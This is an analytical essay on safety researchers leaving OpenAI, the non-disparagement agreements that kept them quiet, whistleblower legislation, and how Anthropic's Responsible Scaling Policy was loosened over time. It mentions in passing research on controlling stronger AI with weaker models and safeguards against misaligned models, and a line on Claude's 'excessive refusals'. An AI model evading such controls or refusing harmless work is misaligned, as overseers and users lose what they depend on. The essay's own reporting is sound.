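Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. He called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company, in posts reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper then published documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Altman may have signed without reading closely. People who believed OpenAI might use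 the clause had a good reason to stay quiet, even if it never did.

On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also dropping the clause from its exit papers and releasing people who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, apologised.

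OpenAI told some former employees by email that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. Its emails to others lifted the ban on criticism but didn't mention the secrecy clause. One former employee who got the second kind of email felt unable to say publicly that they were free until OpenAI's personnel department gave permission. Piper was still confident that most people had been released from the agreement. About half a dozen former staff she had interviewed before the change all told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them.

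### Whether the 2020–2021 leavers signed

Nobody has publicly established whether Amodei's group signed such terms. The *Canaries* post named Jack Clark and Paul Christiano among the former staff whose position would be useful to know, but neither had reported being released.

They may not have signed, even though they left during the years when OpenAI used these agreements. Karnofsky confirmed that he never signed one. Geoffrey Irving, who left for DeepMind in 2019, said the same, and Piper took his case as a sign that OpenAI had not imposed the terms on everyone.

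The best clue is OpenAI's exception for "mutual" agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the person leaving. Hilton's "strong guess" was that the exception covered the original Anthropic group and perhaps a few other senior people. Piper thought it covered Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders. Both were guessing, but Amodei's group negotiated their exit with lawyers, so they were well placed to ask for that promise. Piper thought Christiano had probably been released, if he had ever been bound.

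The group's later statements are some evidence against a strict lifetime ban. Amodei has said in interviews that people he worked for were not honest, and Clark told the New Yorker reporters about the plan to sell AGI to governments. If they had signed, either the terms had ended or they no longer expected OpenAI to sue.

### Other reasons to keep quiet

Beth Barnes signed OpenAI's agreement and later led research at METR, the AI testing group. In the discussion under the *Canaries* post, she said that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions, and that she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. She thought other pressures did more to stop researchers from criticising AI companies.

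Ordinary confidentiality was one limit on what the leavers could say in public. Staff promise not to reveal what they learn at work, so a non-disparagement clause restricts them further only when their criticism rests on public information. Kokotajlo kept his right to criticise OpenAI but was still bound by confidentiality. This probably mattered a lot for Amodei's group, because such promises normally cover the Microsoft contract and discussions among executives. Even if OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause in 2020, the merger provision might have stayed secret.

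Barnes also pointed to the informal power of AI companies. A company that dislikes what a former employee says can lose interest in joint research, enforce confidentiality more strictly or make life harder for the person's friends who still work there. Murati faced something similar after she left OpenAI in 2024 to build her own start-up. In the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, Josh Kushner, an ally of Altman, told her in a call that he was concerned about her "reputation" and that former colleagues now saw her as an "enemy". The reporters interpreted this as a veiled threat. Kushner's representative said the account lacked context, and Altman said he was unaware of the call.

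Finally, Barnes said that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. That option was open to Christiano at his nonprofit, but not to Anthropic's founders. Once they had started a competing company, anything they said against OpenAI looked like advertising. When twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, OpenAI did not directly address their allegations about Altman, according to Fortune (2025), but did mention that some of them now worked at Anthropic. The brief also risked helping Musk, another rival. One signer, Markov, said he had more to lose than to gain by taking part.

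Courtesy and the hope of working together explain the leavers' silence in the first months better than in later years. Amodei's view of leaving may explain some of the later silence. Business Today (2026) quotes him asking why anyone would argue with people whose vision they did not share and whom they did not trust. He meant this as a reason to leave and build something else, but someone who thinks arguing is pointless is also unlikely to explain the argument to outsiders.

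### Anthropic's own agreements

Anthropic also asked some departing employees not to criticise it. After the OpenAI disclosures, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the routine use of these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing them since 1 June 2024, and that anyone who had signed was free to say so.

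One critic replied angrily to McCandlish's statement, taking it to mean that the old agreements had merely been unclear about whether people could mention them. The critic said the agreements they had seen were unambiguous, and that staff had promised never to reveal that the terms existed. A former Anthropic employee confirmed that their own agreement explicitly included this promise, and said the company had since released them from it.

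Anthropic's terms were much milder than OpenAI's because a person who refused to sign risked losing a severance payment rather than equity they had already earned. Such clauses are common in the standard paperwork that lawyers give start-ups, so Anthropic may have used them without much thought. But as at OpenAI, the secrecy meant that outsiders could not know whether a former employee's silence meant anything. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI themselves, so they were unusually well placed to see this problem.

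### What the silence cost

Toner, who joined OpenAI's board after Amodei's group had left, later said Altman had for years withheld information from directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied to them, according to Fortune (2024). She also said he always had a convenient excuse. An excuse is easier to accept if you haven't heard about earlier incidents, and Amodei had been recording some before Toner arrived. The New Yorker reporters thought people might dismiss any single incident in his notes or in Sutskever's memo, but Toner might have seen a pattern sooner if she had had both the notes and the memo.

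Two other directors, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, had less excuse because they were already on the board in 2019. If the Times was right that the group took its complaints to the board, McCauley and D'Angelo could have heard them in person, regardless of what the public knew.

The lack of a public record hurt the board in November 2023. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that Altman's firing was about trust rather than AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Employees and investors would have found the board's one sentence about candour easier to believe if they had already known that a former research director had made similar complaints three years earlier.

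Staff who spoke up privately could make a difference. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review, and McCauley learned of this only because an employee took her aside after a meeting. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing, according to the New Yorker passage in thezvi.

What the leavers kept private did less harm to prospective OpenAI employees who knew them. Jan Leike wrote in 2024 that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for his research. He had co-written a paper with Amodei and Christiano, so he could have asked them privately about the company. A graduate student with no friends there had to rely on the leavers' public statements, and Christiano, who said the most, had the mildest reasons for going and still recommended OpenAI. Applicants also had no way to learn that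 they might one day have to choose between their equity and their right to criticise the company, because former staff could not tell them.

Open Philanthropy lost little from this silence, because Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board and was married to Daniela Amodei. Other funders had almost no evidence to work from. As donations to AI safety grew in 2021 and 2022, some donors must have wondered whether to buy influence inside a laboratory, as Open Philanthropy had. Karnofsky's objection to the capped-profit structure, and the dispute over how OpenAI recorded his vote, would have been some of the most useful evidence for them. He had signed no exit agreement, so he more likely kept quiet because of a director's duty of confidentiality.

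The cost to governments is harder to trace. In the summer of 2017, according to the New Yorker passage in thezvi, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said he had heard things. Altman says he doesn't recall putting it exactly that way. A few months later, OpenAI's executives were discussing selling AGI to governments, including China's. An official who knew about both conversations would have had reason to question Altman about them.

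Lawmakers later had to decide how far to rely on AI companies' promises, without knowing about Microsoft's reported veto over mergers. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argued in 2025 that restrictive agreements at AI companies discourage current and former staff from disclosing information to Congress. But there is no sign that anyone in Amodei's group tried to go to Congress about OpenAI and was stopped by an agreement.

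### The case for discretion

In 2021 the leavers had little evidence that would have convinced a sceptic. Amodei had his notes, but the New Yorker reporters later found nothing conclusive in them. If he had published them, he would have been the head of a new competitor making accusations he could not prove, perhaps in breach of his duties to OpenAI. He might well have lost in court and been ignored afterwards.

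If the Times report is right, the group also took its complaints to the board, which could act on them. That was the proper first step, and a public campaign while the board was deciding could have made a fair hearing less likely. The case for staying quiet is weaker after the board turned them down, because nobody else with power over OpenAI was then in a position to investigate.

Christiano is the best example of what discretion can achieve. He spent five years outside OpenAI without attacking it, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation put him on its board and its safety committee, describing him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He will see evidence that no outside critic can see. The Foundation probably would not have invited him if he had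 spent those years accusing Altman of dishonesty.

However, this benefit goes to the person with the access. Toner, the graduate student and the donor would all have been better off with more information in 2021, and could not have known that Christiano's restraint might prove useful in 2026. It is also unclear whether he can change anything, since he sits on the business's own board only as a non-voting observer.

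### What has changed since 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who go public when those channels fail.

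Barnes thought demands of this kind were a reasonable start, and also liked an idea Christiano had in 2018, while he still worked at OpenAI. A company would mark certain public statements as underlined. Employees could anonymously attach a caveat or contradiction to any underlined statement, and the company would have to display it alongside. If OpenAI had underlined its merge-and-assist clause, Amodei could have added in 2019 that Microsoft was about to get the power to block a merger, without resigning, leaking a contract or accusing anyone of lying. The scheme's weakness is that each company would choose what to underline.

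California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, took effect the following January. Under the act, developers of the most advanced models may not use contracts to stop staff who manage critical safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a superior, but does not give staff the same protection for talking to a journalist. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

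The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers former as well as current workers, who cannot sign its protections away, and in some cases it protects those who go public after officials fail to respond. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone employed in San Francisco.

Neither law would clearly have covered what Amodei knew in 2019. Microsoft's veto over mergers was legal and created no immediate danger. OpenAI's charter was a promise to the public, and a whistleblower law that covers reports of crimes and catastrophes gives little protection to an employee who thinks the company is about to break that promise.

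Congress has moved more slowly. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Its sponsors include Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Under the bill, employees could report a dangerous flaw to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company retaliated, they could win back their jobs and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley announced that 22 groups had written in support. But as of June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate committee that received it on the day Grassley introduced it. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

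Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the proposals, partly because retaliation is hard to prove. They cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues with similar worries may keep quiet rather than risk their jobs.

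On 9 October 2026, three members of the House introduced a broader bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026) linked the bill to a new film about the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen rather than to AI. The explicit mention of former workplaces would matter to people like the 2020–2021 leavers, who had the most to disclose after they left.

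## How the exits of 2024 compare

In 2024 OpenAI lost a second group of safety staff. Some had stayed when Dario Amodei's group resigned, and others had joined since. They left one at a time, and a few criticised the company within days. They could also point to OpenAI's public pledge to devote a fifth of its computing power to the problem they worked on.

### From Kokotajlo to Brundage

The first exits were quiet. William Saunders resigned on 15 February from the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. According to Zvi, he answered "no comment" when asked why. On 11 April OpenAI fired two more researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. These departures show that OpenAI was losing safety staff, but they don't establish that those staff had lost confidence in the company.

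Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, had quit by 18 April and said straight away that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that in 2022 he and his colleagues had planned for AI companies to test for long-term risks and promise publicly how they would react if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Under the plan, lawmakers could then use those promises as a template. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, and Kokotajlo called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan.

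Ilya Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under its leaders, including Altman, and that he was leaving for a personally meaningful project. But six months earlier he had written the case for firing Altman. His farewell is weak evidence of why he left, as Amodei's was in December 2020.

Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever, at first posted only "I resigned." He explained why on 17 May, the day after his last day at work. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and thought it should put much more effort into security, monitoring, preparedness and alignment. His team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He didn't mention Altman or accuse anyone of lying. He ended by telling OpenAI's staff that he believed they could change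 its culture and was counting on them, so he still thought people inside could influence the company, even though he had given up on doing so himself.

The same day, Goldman and Kahn (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment and would fold its work into broader research. OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people still on the team, and Kokotajlo said some had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

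Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and set out an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theory about future ones. This was partly a real disagreement about method. Someone who thinks researchers learn most about safety from current models could reasonably give fewer chips to a team studying superhuman ones. But OpenAI had told the public ten months earlier that controlling superhuman AI was urgent and that nobody knew how to do it.

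John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over alignment after Leike, left for Anthropic in August. He wrote publicly that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he denied that he was leaving because OpenAI's leaders had failed to support alignment research. He should not be counted as a protester, though he evidently thought he could do that work better at Anthropic.

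By the end of that month, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he told Goldman. He thought people were "individually giving up", but admitted he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. Those who had left included Jeffrey Wu, who worked on the scaling laws and InstructGPT and had stayed at OpenAI when many of his co-authors went to Anthropic.

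Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October after more than six years. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, a milder criticism than Leike's because it applies to every frontier lab. He also said that limits on what he could publish were one reason he left. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its work to other departments.

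### A fifth of the computing power

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised that over four years the effort would get a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date". The New Yorker reporters estimated this could be worth more than $1 billion. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Leike told them the team was "a pretty effective retention tool".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, that the team never received that share. OpenAI gave the team much less, through an ordinary budget that the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December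 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

Two years later, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told New Yorker reporters that they put its actual resources at 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but in the passage that thezvi quotes, its denial comes right after the claim about hardware, so it is unclear whether the company also rejects the 1 to 2 percent figure.

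The two percentages don't show that OpenAI delivered a tenth or less of what it had promised, because they have different bases. OpenAI promised a share of a fixed amount, the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The four people described a share of all the computing power the company had while the team was working, and that total was growing.

The promise was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team which of three schedules it meant. The last column below shows how much OpenAI's total computing power would have had to grow under each schedule for 1 to 2 percent of it to be enough to meet the promise.

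| Possible schedule | Share of the mid-2023 amount owed each year | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 percent | 10 to 20 times |
| 20 percent spread evenly over four years | 5 percent | 2.5 to 5 times |
| Most of it in the fourth year | 1 to 2 percent for the first three years | None |

Superalignment lasted ten months. OpenAI is very unlikely to have increased its computing power tenfold in that time, so it almost certainly broke the promise if it meant 20 percent every year. If it meant to spread the total evenly over four years, 1 to 2 percent might have been a modest shortfall or even enough. Kahn's sources said the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the mid-2023 amount, the same base the promise used. But on an even schedule, OpenAI would have owed the team only about 4 percent of that amount by May 2024.

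The executives' behavior is better evidence than either percentage. They turned down the team's requests and then dissolved the team with more than three years of the pledge left. According to the New Yorker passage, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said that, OpenAI had published a number that one of its most senior executives thought was unrealistic.

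Strictly speaking, OpenAI still has until July 2027 to keep the promise, because it pledged the computing power to the effort rather than to one team. Zack Stein-Perlman, a commenter whom Zvi quotes, pointed out in 2024 that a fifth of the 2023 amount might be quite little by 2027. OpenAI could therefore meet the pledge with a fairly small share of its computing power, and prove it by publishing how much it has used for alignment since 2023.

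Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting chips began. Five said it grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. That account is stronger evidence against trying to influence the company from within, because few insiders will ever be better placed to ask for chips than Sutskever was in the summer of 2023, when he was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a director, and had a published promise to cite.

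### Rosie Campbell's testimony

On 7 May 2026, Rosie Campbell testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Campbell had worked on Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and worried especially about a few companies gaining too much control over it. The Mendocino Voice reported that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve the team. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that sort of work.

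According to the same article, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband Superalignment. Fortune reported that the team had been disbanded when it happened, in May 2024, so the later date is probably a mistake by Campbell or the reporter.

OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes huge amounts of computing power, like the amounts Microsoft had supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer is hard to reconcile with Leike's experience, because his team was trying to serve the mission and complained that it had too few chips. OpenAI could afford chips on that scale largely because investors expected products.

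Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, quoting Business Insider, reports that Campbell also said Musk's own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This makes her more believable, because it was unwelcome to the side that had called her. It also fits the rest of her testimony, since a company can neglect work it used to value and still be more careful than a competitor. For a worried researcher choosing where to work, how OpenAI compares with xAI may matter more than how it compares with its own past.

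She said she had supported Altman's return in November 2023 because she thought it was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Business Insider reported that she feared the company would collapse into Microsoft. So at least one of the employees who helped undo the board's decision was a safety researcher who didn't trust Altman.

### The two waves side by side

| Measure | 2020–2021 | 2024 |
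|---|---|---|
| Number | About a dozen within a few months | About 14 of some 30 people working on AGI safety by August, by Kokotajlo's estimate; Brundage and Campbell later |
| Most senior | Vice president of research, vice president of safety and policy, policy director, heads of alignment and interpretability | Chief scientist and another co-founder, head of alignment, senior adviser for AGI readiness |
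| As a group? | Mostly: Amodei's group negotiated its exit together, Christiano left separately | No; OpenAI also fired two researchers |
| Reasons given when leaving | A project with more research and less product work; for Christiano, theoretical research | Loss of confidence in OpenAI (Kokotajlo), its priorities (Leike), limits on publishing (Brundage); no complaint from Sutskever or Schulman |
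| Time before open criticism | About four years for Dario Amodei | None for Kokotajlo, days for Leike |
| Destination | Mostly Anthropic; a nonprofit for Christiano | Anthropic for Leike, Schulman and Todor Markov; a new AI company for Sutskever; independent research for Kokotajlo and Brundage |
| Their teams | Alignment continued under Leike; most interpretability research stopped | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and AGI Readiness and moved the staff elsewhere |

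The people who left in 2024 decided more independently, so their exits are better evidence than a group resignation in which a dozen people may have followed one leader. But they still influenced one another. Sutskever's absence had weakened Leike's team, and Leike resigned almost immediately after him. An insider told Vox, in a passage Zvi quotes, that trust in Altman had collapsed "like dominoes falling one by one".

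Amodei's group organised before leaving and said little in public afterwards. The people who left in 2024 did not organise first, but they criticised OpenAI publicly after leaving. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to SB 1047's sponsor that OpenAI's objections to the bill "do not seem in good faith". Other former staff joined them in public letters. In a declaration filed with the former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees, Fortune reported.

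Circumstances, rather than the character of the people who left, could explain this difference. Few journalists were interested in OpenAI in January 2021, but by 2024 it was one of the best-known companies in the world. Within a week of Leike's statement, OpenAI also began releasing former staff from the agreements that had kept many of them quiet.

The biggest contrast is that OpenAI replaced the head of its alignment team in 2021, and the work appears to have grown, whereas in 2024 it broke up two teams. The breakup doesn't prove that OpenAI did less safety work in total, because researchers spread across a company may have more effect on its products than a separate group would. OpenAI also created a safety and security committee of its board in May 2024, though the committee's initial job was to make recommendations. Three months later, the company appointed Zico Kolter, who studies AI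 security, as a director. But OpenAI no longer had a team devoted solely to preparing for AI smarter than people, so that work would have to compete with more immediate tasks inside each department.

### Whether the second wave confirms the first

When Sutskever and Leike left, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish called them the second generation of safety leaders that OpenAI had lost, in a post that Zvi quotes. The company may have had a lasting fault that drove out each new set of worried staff, which would suggest that Amodei's group had been right. But it may also have become worse because that group had left and fewer senior people remained to object.

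The best evidence for a lasting fault is that people with different loyalties had similar experiences. Sutskever was not Amodei's ally and thought Amodei's conditions for staying were unfair. Yet Amodei and Leike each relied on a commitment that, by their accounts, OpenAI would not honour once it became inconvenient. For Amodei it was the merge-and-assist clause, and for Leike it was the computing power. Amodei's group was still at OpenAI in 2019, so a lack of internal critics can't explain what happened to the clause. The comparison depends heavily on Amodei's notes.

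The timing is also evidence that the first exit did not do most of the damage. If it had, safety work should have declined in 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI's alignment staff appears to have grown, and Kokotajlo believed in 2022 that there was a workable plan. He began to worry before the board crisis, but he told Goldman that the crisis "sealed the deal". Kahn's sources also mostly describe things getting worse after the crisis. The success of ChatGPT and the defeat of the board are more immediate explanations for 2024 than the loss of Amodei's group three years earlier. That loss may still have had a delayed effect, since it left fewer experienced people to resist when commercial pressure rose.

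In 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman AI might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. In 2026, he told New Yorker reporters that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", according to Tech Brew. He may have changed his mind as OpenAI grew, or he may never have shared his safety staff's priorities as fully as they thought.

Some of the 2024 exits may also have been ordinary turnover. OpenAI lost its vice president of people and its heads of nonprofit work and social impact within weeks of Leike's resignation, and Brockman took a long leave that summer. Losing nearly half of a group within months is high turnover by most standards, but Kokotajlo gave no figure for the rest of the company, so it isn't clear how much faster safety staff were leaving than everyone else.

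The 2020–2021 departures also made it easier to leave in 2024, because they led to the founding of Anthropic. Without another leading laboratory run by former colleagues, some who left in 2024 might have stayed despite the same conditions.

The 2024 departures help to settle whether the early safety staff had a lasting effect on OpenAI. Several of the departing critics had joined after Amodei's group resigned, so concern about AI risk outlasted the people who first brought it to the company. Leike had worked on alignment before he joined, however, so his case shows that OpenAI could still recruit people who were already worried, not that working there made people worry. Sutskever is a better example of concern spreading, because he turned to safety after years of pushing for bigger models. His objections also had the largest consequences, though these didn't last.

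Kokotajlo doesn't regret joining OpenAI. He told Goldman that he had learned useful things there and had probably made a positive difference, but that he should have left sooner. This is a more favorable view of working from within than his reason for resigning would suggest.

Judging OpenAI only by who resigns misses some changes in its safety leadership since 2024. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from leading its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare at OpenAI, and the company divided preparedness work among several teams. The team had lost two leaders in less than a year, but a count of departures would include neither because both stayed at OpenAI at the time.

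Joshua Achiam's exit shows the risk of the opposite mistake, which is counting every departure of safety staff as a protest. In 2018, a few months after joining OpenAI, Achiam told Musk at Musk's farewell meeting that his plans for AGI at Tesla were reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague later gave Achiam a statue of the back half of a donkey, with an inscription urging him never to stop being "a jackass for safety", according to 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026). Achiam stayed through both waves of departures. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Achiam, then OpenAI's "chief futurist", was among several witnesses who disputed Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. He had left by early July, less than two months after defending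 OpenAI under oath.

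## Whether Anthropic escaped the pressures its founders left

Several of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 went to Anthropic, presumably expecting it to be different. By then, though, Anthropic also had customers, large investors and a powerful competitor. Since 2022 it has made some expensive decisions for safety, but it has also withdrawn its most important promise, which was to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

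### What caution cost

Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and held it back for about six months. The company was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had arguably had the chance to "seize the ChatGPT moment", and that waiting had "real commercial consequences". The commercial loss is plausible, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway, so the delay can't have held off the race for long.

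Anthropic also funded interpretability research, which Amodei said had no commercial value for about four years, and published the results for anyone to use. Anthropic kept a team on this work throughout, while most of it stopped at OpenAI after Chris Olah left, making this the clearest comparison between the two companies. The sacrifice was probably modest, since a research team costs little compared with training large models, and well-known research helps a company recruit.

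Anthropic gave up more in 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had its first Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners that defend computer systems. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay gave defenders some time but could not keep the capability rare for long. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

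Amodei also cited Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, which are strict enough that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude. In September Anthropic released updated models that addressed customer complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A model that refuses fewer harmless requests isn't necessarily less safe, so the update is weak evidence that Anthropic gave in to customer pressure.

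Anthropic's most public loss came from a dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026. The think tank CNAS (2026) attributes the dispute partly to disagreement over how to handle unreliable or misaligned models in military use. When Anthropic refused the department's terms, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Because a competitor gained the military's business, Anthropic's refusal may have changed who supplied the military more than what the military could do.

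These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money or a lead for safety. They are weaker evidence for the inside strategy, because the people who made them ran the company. An employee at OpenAI who wanted to refuse the same contract would have had to persuade Sam Altman.

### How the scaling policy changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described levels of dangerous ability, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs, and the safeguards that Anthropic would need at each. At the third level, a model could help an unskilled person do biological weapons work that would otherwise require a doctorate in virology. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the earlier policy as including a commitment to pause development. Anthropic accepted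 these obligations whether or not its competitors did the same.

The policy required little of Anthropic at first, because its models were not yet very dangerous. In a public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits four lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, for instance, and in some tests it left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Few companies would disclose a three-day delay, but Anthropic responded partly by giving itself six months between tests instead of three, saying it needed more flexibility.

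| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between tests instead of three; more flexibility | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two thresholds for automating AI research instead of one | More detailed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The third level's security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state | Looser |
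| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral duty to meet the strictest safeguards; new safety roadmaps and risk reports | Much looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer threshold for automating AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and gets regular briefings | Stricter |
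| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Hard to classify |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress must be double the fastest long-run rate seen without much help from AI, where version 3.0 used 2018–2024 as the baseline | Looser if progress had already sped up for other reasons |

The change to the baseline in the last row may date from version 3.1, which reworded the same threshold.

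Version 3.0, by far the most important revision, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If AI could automate the work of Anthropic's own researchers, for example, the company plans to log and analyse all important development work, assess its models' behaviour and publish reports that outsiders have reviewed. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious employee, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to stay in line with them only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. It describes even the goals in its own safety roadmaps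 as "not hard commitments".

The statement about pausing in version 3.1 is accurate, but any company is free to pause whenever it likes. The statement shows that pausing, which the old policy had required, was now optional.

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. This argument is serious and follows from the founders' reasons for starting a competitor. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise the policy. But it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any competitor had forced it to.

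The timing also looks bad. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out confidently. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from models with the wrong goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The rewrite must have taken longer than that to prepare, so it probably wasn't a reaction to one test result. But Anthropic was working on it while it could see that the old rules would soon require more of it.

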